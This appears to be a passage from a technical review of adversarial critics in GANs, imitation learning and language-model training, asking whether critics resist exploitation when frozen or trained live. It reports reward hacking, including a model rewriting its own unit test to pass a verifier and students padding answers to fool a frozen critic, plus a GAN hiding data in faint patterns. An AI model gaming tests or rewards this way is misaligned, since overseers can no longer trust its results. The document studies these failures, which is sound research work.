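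The first generator had encoded the photograph in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern. Random noise of about 3 levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as badly as much stronger noise, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Chu and colleagues could also make the second generator produce any photograph they wanted by adding a faint pattern to practically any map. The necessary changes got smaller during training, so the second generator was becoming easier to control.

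Real maps contain no such pattern, so the map critic could in principle have rejected it. Chu and colleagues do not mention using a stabilizer, and they judged training by whether the images looked realistic. They measured the hidden information by its effect on the reconstruction, not on the critic's score. The experiment therefore shows that the critic failed to stop the pattern, but not that the pattern raised the critic's score.

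This differs from the StyleGAN cases because another part of the loss rewarded the flaw. When a critic is combined with a second objective, the generator can use anything the critic doesn't penalize to satisfy that objective.

### Missing variety

A flaw can also belong to a whole collection of images, each of which looks fine. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for missing variety using the birthday paradox, the fact that among only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. If a generator makes $N$ different images equally often, the probability of at least one duplicate among $s$ samples is about

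$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

which reaches 50% at $s \approx 1.18\sqrt{N}$. One can therefore estimate $N$ from the number of samples it takes to find a duplicate.

A generator almost never produces two images that are identical pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They drew a batch of images, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed practically the same picture. They repeated this with new batches.

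On celebrity faces, a DCGAN produced a duplicate in at least half of all batches of about 400 images. This puts $N$, the estimated number of distinct images the generator can produce, at roughly 115,000, or 160,000 by Arora and Zhang's simpler rule of squaring the batch size. The training set had more than 200,000 images. A mixture of three DCGANs, a method meant partly to stabilize training, did no better. ALI, which also trains a network to map images back to the generator's input, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates as often. The duplicates were not copies of training images.

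A generator that made one image 10% of the time would fail the test even if the rest of its output were endlessly varied, although that repetition would also be a flaw. On bedroom photographs, the test was inconclusive because the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with critics of eight sizes, keeping the other settings fixed. The variety of the output grew almost in proportion to the critic's size before leveling off. They call this a crude test, but it fits the earlier theorem that a critic of limited size can't detect missing variety beyond a certain point. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that the training objective of methods like ALI can't rule out missing variety either.

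Giving the critic several images at once would not help it much. Even if it could compare every pair in a batch of 32, a batch from a generator with 160,000 equally likely images would contain a duplicate only about once in 320 batches.

### Is the fresh classifier's job too easy?

A fresh classifier has advantages that the critic lacked. Pathak and Dufour's face classifiers could train to convergence on 840,000 images from 15 fixed generators, whereas the critic trained against only one generator, which kept changing.

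Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018) show in *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* that a network can learn poorly when its training task keeps changing. They trained a classifier to recognize each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, switching every 1,000 steps. Accuracy dropped at every switch, and the second pass through the classes went no better than the first. They saw a similar problem in a GAN's critic with spectral normalization. For the first 500,000 steps, its internal features became more useful for recognizing ImageNet classes, but then they became less useful. Training the critic to also predict how an image had been rotated prevented the decline.

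So a fresh classifier's success doesn't show that the critic's architecture was inadequate. But the generator's reward came from the actual critic, and that reward was inaccurate whatever the reason the critic missed a flaw. The moving target also seems a poor explanation for the droplets, since they appeared in nearly every image.

Weak generators could also make classification easier. Pathak and Dufour's faces had an FID of about 37, while Karras and colleagues reported 2.84 for StyleGAN2 at a higher resolution. The figures may not be comparable, but the gap is large. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) largely settles this concern by testing a pretrained StyleGAN2 with an FID of 2.8. A simple classifier given only summary statistics of each image's frequencies was still right 99% of the time.

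Many of these flaws are invisible to people, so they are harmless if the goal is a convincing picture. For the same reason, a detection rate of 99% is not evidence that the critic would reward an obviously bad image. An invisible trace matters more when another network reads the output, as in CycleGAN. Droplets and duplicates are visible, and FID is a poor guide to which flaws people would mind. Karras and colleagues show two cat generators with the same FID of 8.53, one of which produces cats with the right shape noticeably more often.

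### Flaws a critic cannot represent and flaws it has not learned

Suppose a critic's first operation is to average each pair of neighboring pixels. Brightening one pixel of every pair and darkening the other by the same amount adds stripes to the image but leaves the averages, and therefore the score, unchanged. Training cannot fix this, because the critic cannot represent the difference. If the critic applies learned filters before averaging, it can turn the stripes into a signal that averaging preserves, but it will learn to do so only if detecting them lowers its training loss.

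Researchers disagree about why GANs get fine detail wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, argue that the critic's architecture is responsible because it repeatedly shrinks the image, which discards or scrambles fine detail. When they altered the high frequencies of 1,000 photographs, the average score from a StyleGAN critic trained with R1 hardly changed unless they altered a wide band of frequencies.

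Schwarz and colleagues found that critics can detect high frequencies when these are strong enough. They made artificial images with equally strong low and high frequencies, then used the critic's gradient to adjust the pixels of a second set directly. Both frequencies were corrected at about the same pace, whichever downsampling method the critic used. The critic struggled with faint frequencies, and high frequencies are faint in photographs. This experiment is more convincing than Chen and colleagues' test because it separates frequency from strength. If a trained critic's score is insensitive to high frequencies, as in Chen and colleagues' test, the cause could equally be that the critic never learned to use them.

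The R1 penalty may add to the problem. For a critic's score to drop by $s$ when a pattern of strength $d$ is added to a real image, the score must fall with an average slope of $s/d$ between the two images. If the slope at the real image is similar, the penalty grows with $(s/d)^2$, so halving the pattern's strength quadruples the penalty for the same drop in score. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

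Giving the critic the missing information helps only partly. Schwarz and colleagues fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with a second critic that saw only the strength of each frequency:

| Images | Classifier accuracy before | Classifier accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |

The frequencies improved, but the FID got worse each time. The second critic also can't distinguish between images with the same frequency strengths, even when the images are very different.

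Sometimes a generator keeps producing poor images alongside better ones even though its critic's features could be used to tell them apart. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) took a finished ImageNet GAN with spectral normalization and a slower-learning generator, and trained one new layer on top of its critic. Using the new scores to discard some of the generator's images raised the Inception Score from 52.34 to 61.44 and lowered the FID from 18.21 to 17.14, so the critic's features evidently still distinguished better images from worse ones.

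## What happens when a generator keeps optimizing against a frozen critic?

Azadi and colleagues found that a critic's features can be good enough to sort a finished generator's images. Training the generator against a frozen critic is a much harder test of the critic, because the generator can change its output in whatever way raises the score. If a higher score always meant a better image, this training would improve the images or at worst leave them unchanged.

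### BigGAN's freezing experiments

Brock and colleagues resumed a BigGAN run from checkpoints saved before it collapsed, after making one change. The critic had spectral normalization throughout.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Freeze the generator | The critic stays stable, and its loss slowly falls toward zero |
| Freeze the critic | The generator collapses at once, and the critic's loss rises above 300, against a normal range of 0 to 3 |
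| Lower the critic's learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's learning rate | Collapse comes later, sometimes by more than 100,000 steps, but the images stop improving or slowly get worse |
| Raise either learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Take more critic steps per generator step | No effect, or a later collapse with stalled training |

The jump in loss shows that the generator was succeeding at its task, so the collapse probably didn't happen because its optimizer failed to cope with the change. For a generated image with raw score $f(x)$, the critic's hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 + f(x))$. A frozen critic's scores for photographs don't change, so nearly all of the 300 must come from generated images. Their average raw score was therefore about 300, even though the images were worthless.

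Before the freeze, the same critic had been part of a run with normal losses and excellent images, and freezing it did not change its weights. The images had stayed good because the critic kept adapting to correct whatever the generator produced next, so stable joint training is not evidence of a sound critic. The learning-rate results fit this explanation, since the generator also collapsed when the critic learned too slowly.

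Brock and colleagues judged these runs by the critic's loss and the visible collapse, and give no FID for the frozen run.

### The same result in smaller GANs

BigGAN was already close to collapse, so it might be unusual. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, ran the test on three ordinary GANs, each with a different stabilizer: weight clipping, the WGAN-GP penalty and spectral normalization. They trained each on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the critic and trained only the generator for another 10,000.

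In all six of Farnia and Ozdaglar's runs, the generator's loss fell rapidly from the start and the pictures, which they judged by eye, completely lost their quality. Their findings cover two of the most popular stabilizers and suggest that BigGAN's collapse was not due only to its scale.

They also prove that some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium at all, even when the critic is the best possible one. A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, but the generator can only make bell curves with a standard deviation of at most 1. The closest it can get is a curve of width 1 centered on 0. The best critic with a slope of at most 1 is then

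$$f(x) = |x|$$

because the real data are more spread out, so a value far from 0 is more likely to be real. Real examples average about 1.6 under this critic and generated ones 0.8.

Once the critic is frozen, the generator can't widen its curve, but it can still move it. If it centers the curve on 10, its output scores 10 on average, about six times as much as the real data, and moving the curve farther out raises the score without limit. This critic is optimal and obeys the slope limit everywhere, so neither better training nor a stricter stabilizer would have helped.

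The effect of freezing the critic depends on the direction of the generator's error. If the generator can only make curves that are too *wide*, the best critic is $-|x|$, and freezing it leaves the generator where it was. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that an equilibrium does exist in that case.

### Resting at a saddle

Training can settle at a point where the generator could still gain against the current critic. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain this with a small game. The generator has two parameters and the critic has one, $\varphi$, and each player tries to lower its own loss:

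$$L_G = (\theta_2 - \varphi\theta_1 - 1)^2 - \tfrac12(\theta_1 + \varphi\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_D = \varphi(5\theta_1 + 4\theta_2 - 9)$$

The players can rest at $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$. If we freeze the critic there, the generator's loss becomes

$$L_G = (\theta_2 - 1)^2 - \tfrac12(\theta_1 - 1)^2$$

This surface is a saddle that curves up along $\theta_2$ and down along $\theta_1$, so the generator can lower its loss by moving $\theta_1$ away from 1. With very small steps, if $\theta_1$ starts 0.01 away from 1, it is about 1.5 away after 5 units of training time and 220 away after 10.

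With a live critic, the same small error dies out. Near the resting point, $\theta_1$ changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta_1 = (\theta_1 - 1) + \varphi$$

If $\theta_1$ drifts above 1, the critic lowers $\varphi$ below 0, which pushes $\theta_1$ back. The eigenvalues show that every deviation eventually shrinks, the slowest by about 17% per unit of time. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that rolls off a stationary saddle but can be trapped by one that rotates fast enough.

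They then looked for saddles in real GANs. They trained WGAN-GP and a standard GAN with Goodfellow and colleagues' alternative generator loss on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two bell curves. They judged stability by computing the largest eigenvalues of the two-player dynamics at the end of training. They looked for saddles by computing the curvature of each player's loss with the other player held fixed.

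In every case, the generator ended at a saddle point rather than a minimum, although its images scored well. On CIFAR-10 with the standard loss, the critic was at a saddle point too. Most end points were stable for the generator and critic together, and the unstable ones gave similar image quality. The critics trained on digits used spectral normalization, and WGAN-GP adds a gradient penalty.

Berard and colleagues did not move the generators off their saddle points, so their results show only that a higher score was available. Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment suggests what happens to the images when a generator changes to reach a higher score. The curved Dirac-GAN critic from an earlier section is a simple example of both, since its score is lowest exactly at the generator's equilibrium.

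### Stability that needs two moving players

Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, go further and argue that GANs work *because* of points like these. They define implicit competitive regularization as the appearance of stable points that exist only while both players train. Their example is

$$\min_x \max_y \; x^2 + 10xy + y^2$$

For any fixed $x$, the maximizing player can increase $y$ forever. But if both players take gradient steps of size 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$, $(x,y)$ spirals into $(0,0)$, getting about 4% closer per step. If both step sizes are 0.03, it spirals outward.

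In this game the critic's variable, $y$, is the one that would run away. Reversing the signs of the two squares gives a version closer to BigGAN:

$$\min_x \max_y \; -x^2 + 10xy - y^2$$

Here the generator diverges if the critic stops learning. The pair again converges with step sizes of 0.01 for the generator and 0.09 for the critic, but freezing the critic at 0 makes the generator's distance from 0 grow by 2% per step. With both step sizes at 0.03, the pair diverges even though the critic is still learning. BigGAN's critic likewise had to learn faster than the generator, and lowering the critic's learning rate brought on the collapse.

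Schäfer and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, with no explicit stabilizer on the critic. After 9,000 steps, the images were good and the losses were fairly stable, although training would have diverged eventually. They saved both networks at that point.

First they froze the generator and trained only the critic. Its loss fell quickly to almost zero, and its weights and scores moved away from the checkpoint much faster than in joint training. Then they froze this over-trained critic and trained the generator against it for a few steps. The critic's loss rose sharply, whereas it rose only slowly when the generator trained against the frozen checkpoint critic.

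The critic with the better loss and higher accuracy was easier to beat, so accuracy against the current generator is a poor guide to how hard a critic will be to beat once frozen. Frozen critics also do not all fail at the same speed, since the checkpoint critic's loss rose slowly whereas BigGAN collapsed immediately. But Schäfer and colleagues report the critic's loss and not the quality of the images, so the slow rise could have come from better digits or from exploitation.

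Competitive gradient descent is an optimizer in which each player's update anticipates the other's response. Over-training the critic with it made the critic even harder to beat than the checkpoint critic. On CIFAR-10, competitive gradient descent reached a higher Inception Score with no regularizer than standard training did with the WGAN-GP penalty or spectral normalization. This is some evidence that a method for stabilizing training can also make the critic more robust, at least for a few steps.

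Schäfer and colleagues argue that points that depend on both the generator and the critic changing have good images because of how critics learn. These points are most stable where the critic can only improve slowly, and a critic learns subtle flaws more slowly than obvious ones. They trained new critics against frozen CIFAR-10 generators of varying quality. The critics learned more slowly against the better generators, though all of them eventually reached near-perfect accuracy. If this account is right, the useful information lies in how the critic changes during training, and freezing the critic discards it.

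### A converged critic that prefers bad behavior

A frozen critic's ranking of behavior can be wrong before anyone optimizes against it. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) showed this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In imitation learning, the policy receives only the critic's scores and not its gradient, which might make the critic harder to exploit but doesn't correct a wrong ranking.

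In one experiment, researchers trained a policy with GAIL and saved the critic every five iterations. They trained a second policy on the true reward and recorded its behavior at each iteration, so the recordings progressed from clumsy to skilled. Then they scored every recording with every saved critic.

Early critics classified the clumsy behavior as non-expert, but the converged critic did not, and it rewarded low-return behavior more than high-return behavior. Yet GAIL had worked well by the usual standard, with a return of 4,252 on this task against the expert's 3,930. The critic had no gradient penalty or spectral normalization, but it learned faster than the policy and trained on a buffer of about ten iterations of data.

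Luo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the forgetting that replay is meant to prevent. The converged critic can no longer reject the clumsy behavior that an untrained policy starts with, so it may steer the policy the wrong way from the first step.

To measure how often a learned reward gives the right guidance, researchers used it to train new policies under altered gravity, which makes the test harder. After each update, they checked whether the learned and true returns had moved in the same direction. The table shows the share of updates where the two returns did so. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

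| Task | GAIL | GAIL, full replay | AIRL, states only | AIRL, states and actions | VAIL | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The policies trained alongside GAIL's critic reached at least 97% of the expert's return on all four tasks in the original environments. But on Ant, GAIL's final reward pointed the wrong way about three times out of four.

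Two of the columns involve stabilizers, full replay and VAIL. Full replay keeps everything the policy has done. It helped on three tasks but hurt on HalfCheetah. VAIL stabilizes training by limiting how much information about its input the critic can use. It did well on Hopper but worse than chance on Ant and HalfCheetah.

Luo and colleagues' own method, DARL, averages the rewards of all the saved critics so that early critics can still penalize clumsy behavior. It also limits what the critic can infer about the next state. DARL did best everywhere, though the test counts only the direction of each change, not its size.

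### Retraining policies on saved rewards

GAIL's final reward can fail even when gravity is unchanged. Luo and colleagues used it to train new policies in the original environments, and none reached expert performance on any of the four tasks. Policies trained with an average of saved critics reached expert performance on three. On Hopper, the average worked better without the restriction on next-state information.

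Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern in *EvIL*. Rewards from GAIL-like training consistently failed to produce optimal policies when used to train from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. *EvIL* attributes this to the fact that no policy in GAIL ever optimizes fully against any one critic. Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, trained a policy to completion against every new version of the reward. GAIL updates the critic after each small policy step, which takes far less computation.

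The remedy combines several reward models, occasional resets of the policy to a random state, and a more stable loss. Together, these made retraining considerably more effective. The more stable loss may have helped make the reward more reusable, but it is the resets that expose the reward to unfamiliar behavior and the extra models that average out individual errors.

Retraining can fail even when the policy isn't exploiting the critic. Sapora and colleagues point out that adding a bonus $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ doesn't change which policy is best, whatever the function $\Phi$. In their setup, the bonuses cancel over a whole episode. But the choice of $\Phi$ can make learning much faster or much slower, so a policy may fail because a correct reward provides too little guidance early on. Luo and colleagues' HalfCheetah test is stronger evidence of a bad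 critic because it compares scores directly, without retraining.

Some adversarial rewards do transfer. The best-known method is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). AIRL builds the policy's own probability of an action, $\pi(a|s)$, into the critic:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

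Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ settles at 1/2 as usual, but this now requires $e^f = \pi(a|s)$. So $f$ still ranks actions by how likely the expert is to take them, whereas GAIL's critic becomes constant. The function $h$ is meant to absorb bonuses of the kind just described, and $g$ is the part to reuse.

AIRL beat GAIL by a wide margin on tasks that required transfer to a changed environment, and the two performed about equally on ordinary imitation tasks. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reused a learned reward to train policies under certain changes in dynamics, without new demonstrations.

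However, in Luo and colleagues' comparison, AIRL's rewards were often no better than chance. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that pairing AIRL with soft actor-critic, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, improves imitation but makes it harder to separate the reward from everything else the critic has learned. Improving imitation can therefore make the recovered reward worse.

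*Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) modifies AIRL to stabilize training, partly by standardizing the rewards and taking several policy steps per critic step. Even so, it reuses a reward model from an earlier iteration because the final one may have overfitted.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) shows that a reward function learned from several experts' pooled demonstrations can reward the experts' personal habits. A policy trained on it may then copy those habits and fail when the environment's dynamics change. Penalizing features whose link to expert behavior varies between experts improved the results.

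### Nonsense that a dialogue critic rewards

In *Limitation Learning*, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) trained GAIL on film dialogue, with a policy that writes a reply to a single line and a critic that judges whether the reply came from the film. They then tested the trained critic for blind spots by giving it random sequences of five tokens (words or punctuation marks). Most scored poorly, but a few nonsensical ones received high rewards.

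The study is small, with lines of at most five tokens and a vocabulary of 1,929 tokens. Still, that allows about 27 quadrillion different five-token replies. If only one in a million fooled the critic, that would be about 27 billion replies. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar don't report the actual share.

It is also not a clear example of stable training. They first trained the policy to copy the film replies, then took five critic steps for each policy step, and they mention no gradient penalty or spectral normalization. They judged stability from the loss and accuracy curves, and they describe the policy's loss as "inherently unstable" because it jumps whenever the critic improves.

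They also didn't train a policy against the frozen critic, so the experiment found blind spots but didn't test whether a policy would reach them. But the policy's own best-scoring replies are not encouraging. One reply to "i was just wondering" was "ok what ? she good ?". The critic seems to have rewarded a word or two followed by a question mark, a common pattern in the films.

### "The critic was never meant to be used alone"

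A natural reply is that a critic is a training tool. Brock and colleagues take this view of memorization, and it applies equally to freezing. If the critic is discarded after training, it doesn't matter what would have happened had the generator kept optimizing. BigGAN's users got good images from a generator saved before the collapse.

This answer is reasonable as long as the critic keeps learning and keeps up with whatever is optimizing against it. It doesn't work for inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is to learn the reward itself, or when someone reuses a critic from a successful run for a new purpose.

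Using the critic as a filter is the mildest case, because picking the best of 16 images can only select from what the generator already makes. If one output in a million falls into a blind spot, only about one batch of 16 in 60,000 will contain one. Azadi and colleagues' success with rejection sampling is consistent with this, although they retrained the critic's last layer first. The risk grows with the number of candidates, and it is also higher when the images come from a different generator whose outputs the critic wasn't trained on.

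A judge that compares different models needs scores that mean the same thing for all of them, but an adversarial critic's scores are relative and don't meet this requirement. Luo and colleagues' converged critic would have ranked a beginner above a skilled runner even without any optimization against it.

A fixed reward is the most dangerous way to use a critic, because the policy can take any number of steps toward whatever scores highly. BigGAN and all six of Farnia and Ozdaglar's runs broke down when the generator kept training against a fixed critic. Fixed rewards are still tempting for language models because they take less compute than a live critic, and a later section compares the two directly in distillation. Averaging critics from different stages of training made fixed rewards much more usable in Luo and colleagues' simulated robots, but those critics had been trained on behavior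 like the new policy's, and not on what a policy might do after it surpassed the old one.

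## Do language-model critics trained alongside the policy resist exploitation?

Since 2025, several groups have trained text critics alongside a language model. One of them compared a live critic, which kept training, with a frozen one and found that the live critic resisted exploitation much better. The evidence is strongest on tasks where a program can check the answer, but even on those tasks, live critics needed replay or other help to keep up with the policy.

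### A frozen critic against a live one

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a larger model that returns only text. In their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the small model, or student, is the generator. For each prompt, the critic compares the teacher's answer $y_T$ with the student's answer $y_S$ and minimizes

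$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)$$

where $D$ is the raw score. The student's reward is $D(y_S)$. It learns through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt, here eight, and converts their rewards $r_i$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

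Training used 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In a warm-up epoch, the student copied the teacher's answers while the critic learned to tell the two apart. Two adversarial epochs followed, about 1,600 steps. The stabilizers were the warm-up, the pairwise loss and a weak penalty on the student for drifting from a reference model. The critic had no gradient penalty, spectral normalization or replay.

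GPT-4o graded the trained students on a scale where 50 means equal to a reference answer. The largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 50.0 to 52.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers reached 50.6, and the teacher itself scored 51.7. The gains depended on the critic's initial strength. Without the critic's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a critic more than twice its size lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8.

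Ye and colleagues froze a student after warm-up, trained a critic on its answers for two epochs, and used that critic as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the critic with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers average about 330. When the critic instead trained alongside the student, answers showed no such growth through the end of training. The comparison used answer length to measure both stability and exploitation.

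This resembles BigGAN, whose generator collapsed as soon as its critic stopped learning. The frozen critic had probably learned that longer answers look more like the teacher's. That may have been true of the answers it trained on, but it had never been trained to compare a 1,300-token answer with a normal one. A critic that keeps training makes that comparison as soon as the student's answers grow too long, and can then learn to score them lower.

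### How fair is the comparison?

The frozen critic was also at a disadvantage because all its examples of student writing came from one fixed student. The live critic trained on answers from a student that changed at every step, so its examples were more recent and more varied. Ye and colleagues did not test the effects of recency and variety separately. They could have frozen the critic at the end of a successful GAD run and trained a new student against it, or trained a critic on answers from many stages of the student before freezing it. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, averaging critics from different stages made fixed rewards much more usable, so variety may account for part of the difference.

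The choice of checkpoints also favors GAD's reported scores. For each run, Ye and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. This does not affect the length curves in the frozen-critic comparison, but the final scores cannot show whether answers sometimes grew too long during training.

Even the selected students wrote longer answers than their teacher. The table gives the average tokens per answer on held-out prompts from the training source, where the teacher averaged 329.

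| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

Ye and colleagues write that GAD keeps the original model's answer lengths. That is roughly true on some of their other test sets, but on this one all five students' answers were 13 to 33% longer than the teacher's. This may be a much milder form of the frozen critic's failure, or the longer answers may have been better. GPT-4o's grades can't distinguish between these explanations because its instructions include "level of detail" among the things to reward. Human annotators preferred GAD's answers to both alternatives in most comparisons, which favors the explanation that the longer answers were better, though length can also sway people.

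### A critic that guards a flawed verifier

A critic can also defend another reward against exploitation. *Right in the Right Way* describes VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), an MIT method for tasks where a program, the verifier, checks each answer. The reward is

$$R(y) = V(y)\cdot D(\phi(y))$$

where $V$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, $D$ is the critic's probability that the answer is a demonstration, and $\phi$ selects the part of the answer that the critic receives.

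The MIT researchers tested VARL on a task with a deliberate loophole. The model must combine three or four integers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but the training reward runs whatever test the model returns, so the model can easily pass by rewriting the test. The researchers measured exploitation by counting how often an answer passed the returned test but failed the original.

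All runs started from a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations. With the verifier alone, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. Penalizing it for diverging from the fine-tuned model did not help, possibly because an answer that changes the test still shares most of its text with one that doesn't. More than 96% of its answers exploited the loophole at all three penalty strengths, including zero. With the critic, exploitation fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a verifier that had no loophole.

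Cheating briefly became more common around step 30 despite the critic, then fell back to almost nothing. The researchers suggest that once cheating was common, the critic learned to recognize it as the model's own work, a correction that a frozen critic cannot make.

Such a correction can only go so far, because about 10% of the demonstrations, which came from another language model, also cheated. Suppose the policy's cheating looks just like theirs and every answer passes. If 90% of the policy's answers cheat, the formula for the best possible critic gives a cheating answer $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest one 0.9. But if only 1% cheat, a cheating answer gets $0.1/(0.1+0.01) \approx 0.91$ and an honest one about 0.48, so the critic would encourage cheating until it was as common as in the demonstrations.

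The actual policy ended well below 10%. Perhaps it cheated differently from the demonstrators, so the critic could tell the difference. An adversarial critic still rewards similarity to the demonstrations, including their faults. *Right in the Right Way* cautions that VARL will not always prevent reward hacking.

Multiplying the two rewards also mattered. When the researchers added them instead, a cheating answer still received the verifier's full reward after the critic rejected it, and performance on this task was substantially worse.

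To stabilize training, VARL used the warm-up and the buffer of recent answers described in the first section, and drew half of the policy's answers in each critic batch from a random sample of all its answers so far. The critic also skipped its update whenever it was at least 80% accurate on the latest answers, so that it would not get too far ahead of the policy. The researchers judged stability from reward and answer-length curves, and say that engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

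*Cooper*, a 2025 method, also updates a reward model for mathematics alongside the policy. A rule-based checker that is rarely wrong when it accepts an answer supplies examples of correct work, and the reward model learns to score these above incorrect answers. The reward model differs from a usual adversarial critic because its examples are labelled by correctness, not just by who wrote them. Average accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the main aim was to prevent reward hacking.

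The live-music study from the first section is closer to VARL. Its policy plays chords to accompany a melody as it unfolds, and rewarding harmony alone pushes it toward safe, repetitive chords. Adding a live critic trained on real music made the accompaniment more varied, and expert musicians who played with the system responded well. Variety and player feedback are useful evidence because they don't depend on the critic's score, but they would not reveal every way of fooling it.

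### What the critic misses by design

VARL's results on fixing faulty programs show the limits of a critic without a verifier. The demonstrations were 22,000 human repairs, which usually change only a few lines. Training with the unit tests alone improved accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as those in the human repairs. Training with the critic alone also taught the model to make small edits, but did not improve its accuracy.

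The critic had learned what a human repair looks like, but not how to tell whether it works. A short, tidy edit can therefore score well even if it is wrong, though correctness is what matters most to a programmer. *Right in the Right Way* points out that the critic would have worked as a verifier if correctness had been easy to learn from demonstrations.

The feature map $\phi$ deliberately creates blind spots by hiding information from the critic. For program repairs, it passes on only the finished program, without the model's written reasoning. For short stories, a separate language model summarizes each story's plot, style and tone, and the critic compares the summaries. When the critic received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter, training became less stable, and the verifier's reward was lower.

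The summaries made training more stable and the stories better. The win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge not used in training. The stories also stayed closer to the variety of human ones. More than half of the stories from a policy trained only to score well with a judge had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

Any two answers with the same summary $\phi(y)$ get the same critic score, however different they are. If the summary leaves out clumsy sentences, the critic cannot penalize them. Here, the judge that serves as the verifier reads the full story and may catch what the summary omits. A feature map is therefore riskier when the critic is the only source of reward.

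### Comparing answers in pairs

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used only expert answers, and no verifier, to train models to reason. In its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), one language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer. The critic receives a question with an expert's answer and a policy answer, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

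| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

With the reward values used for the mathematical tasks, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever it has less than a 55% chance of picking correctly. The tie option matters as the policy improves, because a critic without it would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the policy would get a reward of 0 or 1 at random. With the option, the policy gets a steady 0.6. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time.

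On the puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning on the expert answers and 57.7% for training with a true verifier. On a broad collection of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO reached 57.5%, compared with 42.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% for training with a verifier. Cai and colleagues scored these tasks with a ground-truth checker that played no part in RARO's training. If the policy had learned to exploit the critic instead of solving the problems, these scores would have been lower, so they are among the best results in favor of live critics.

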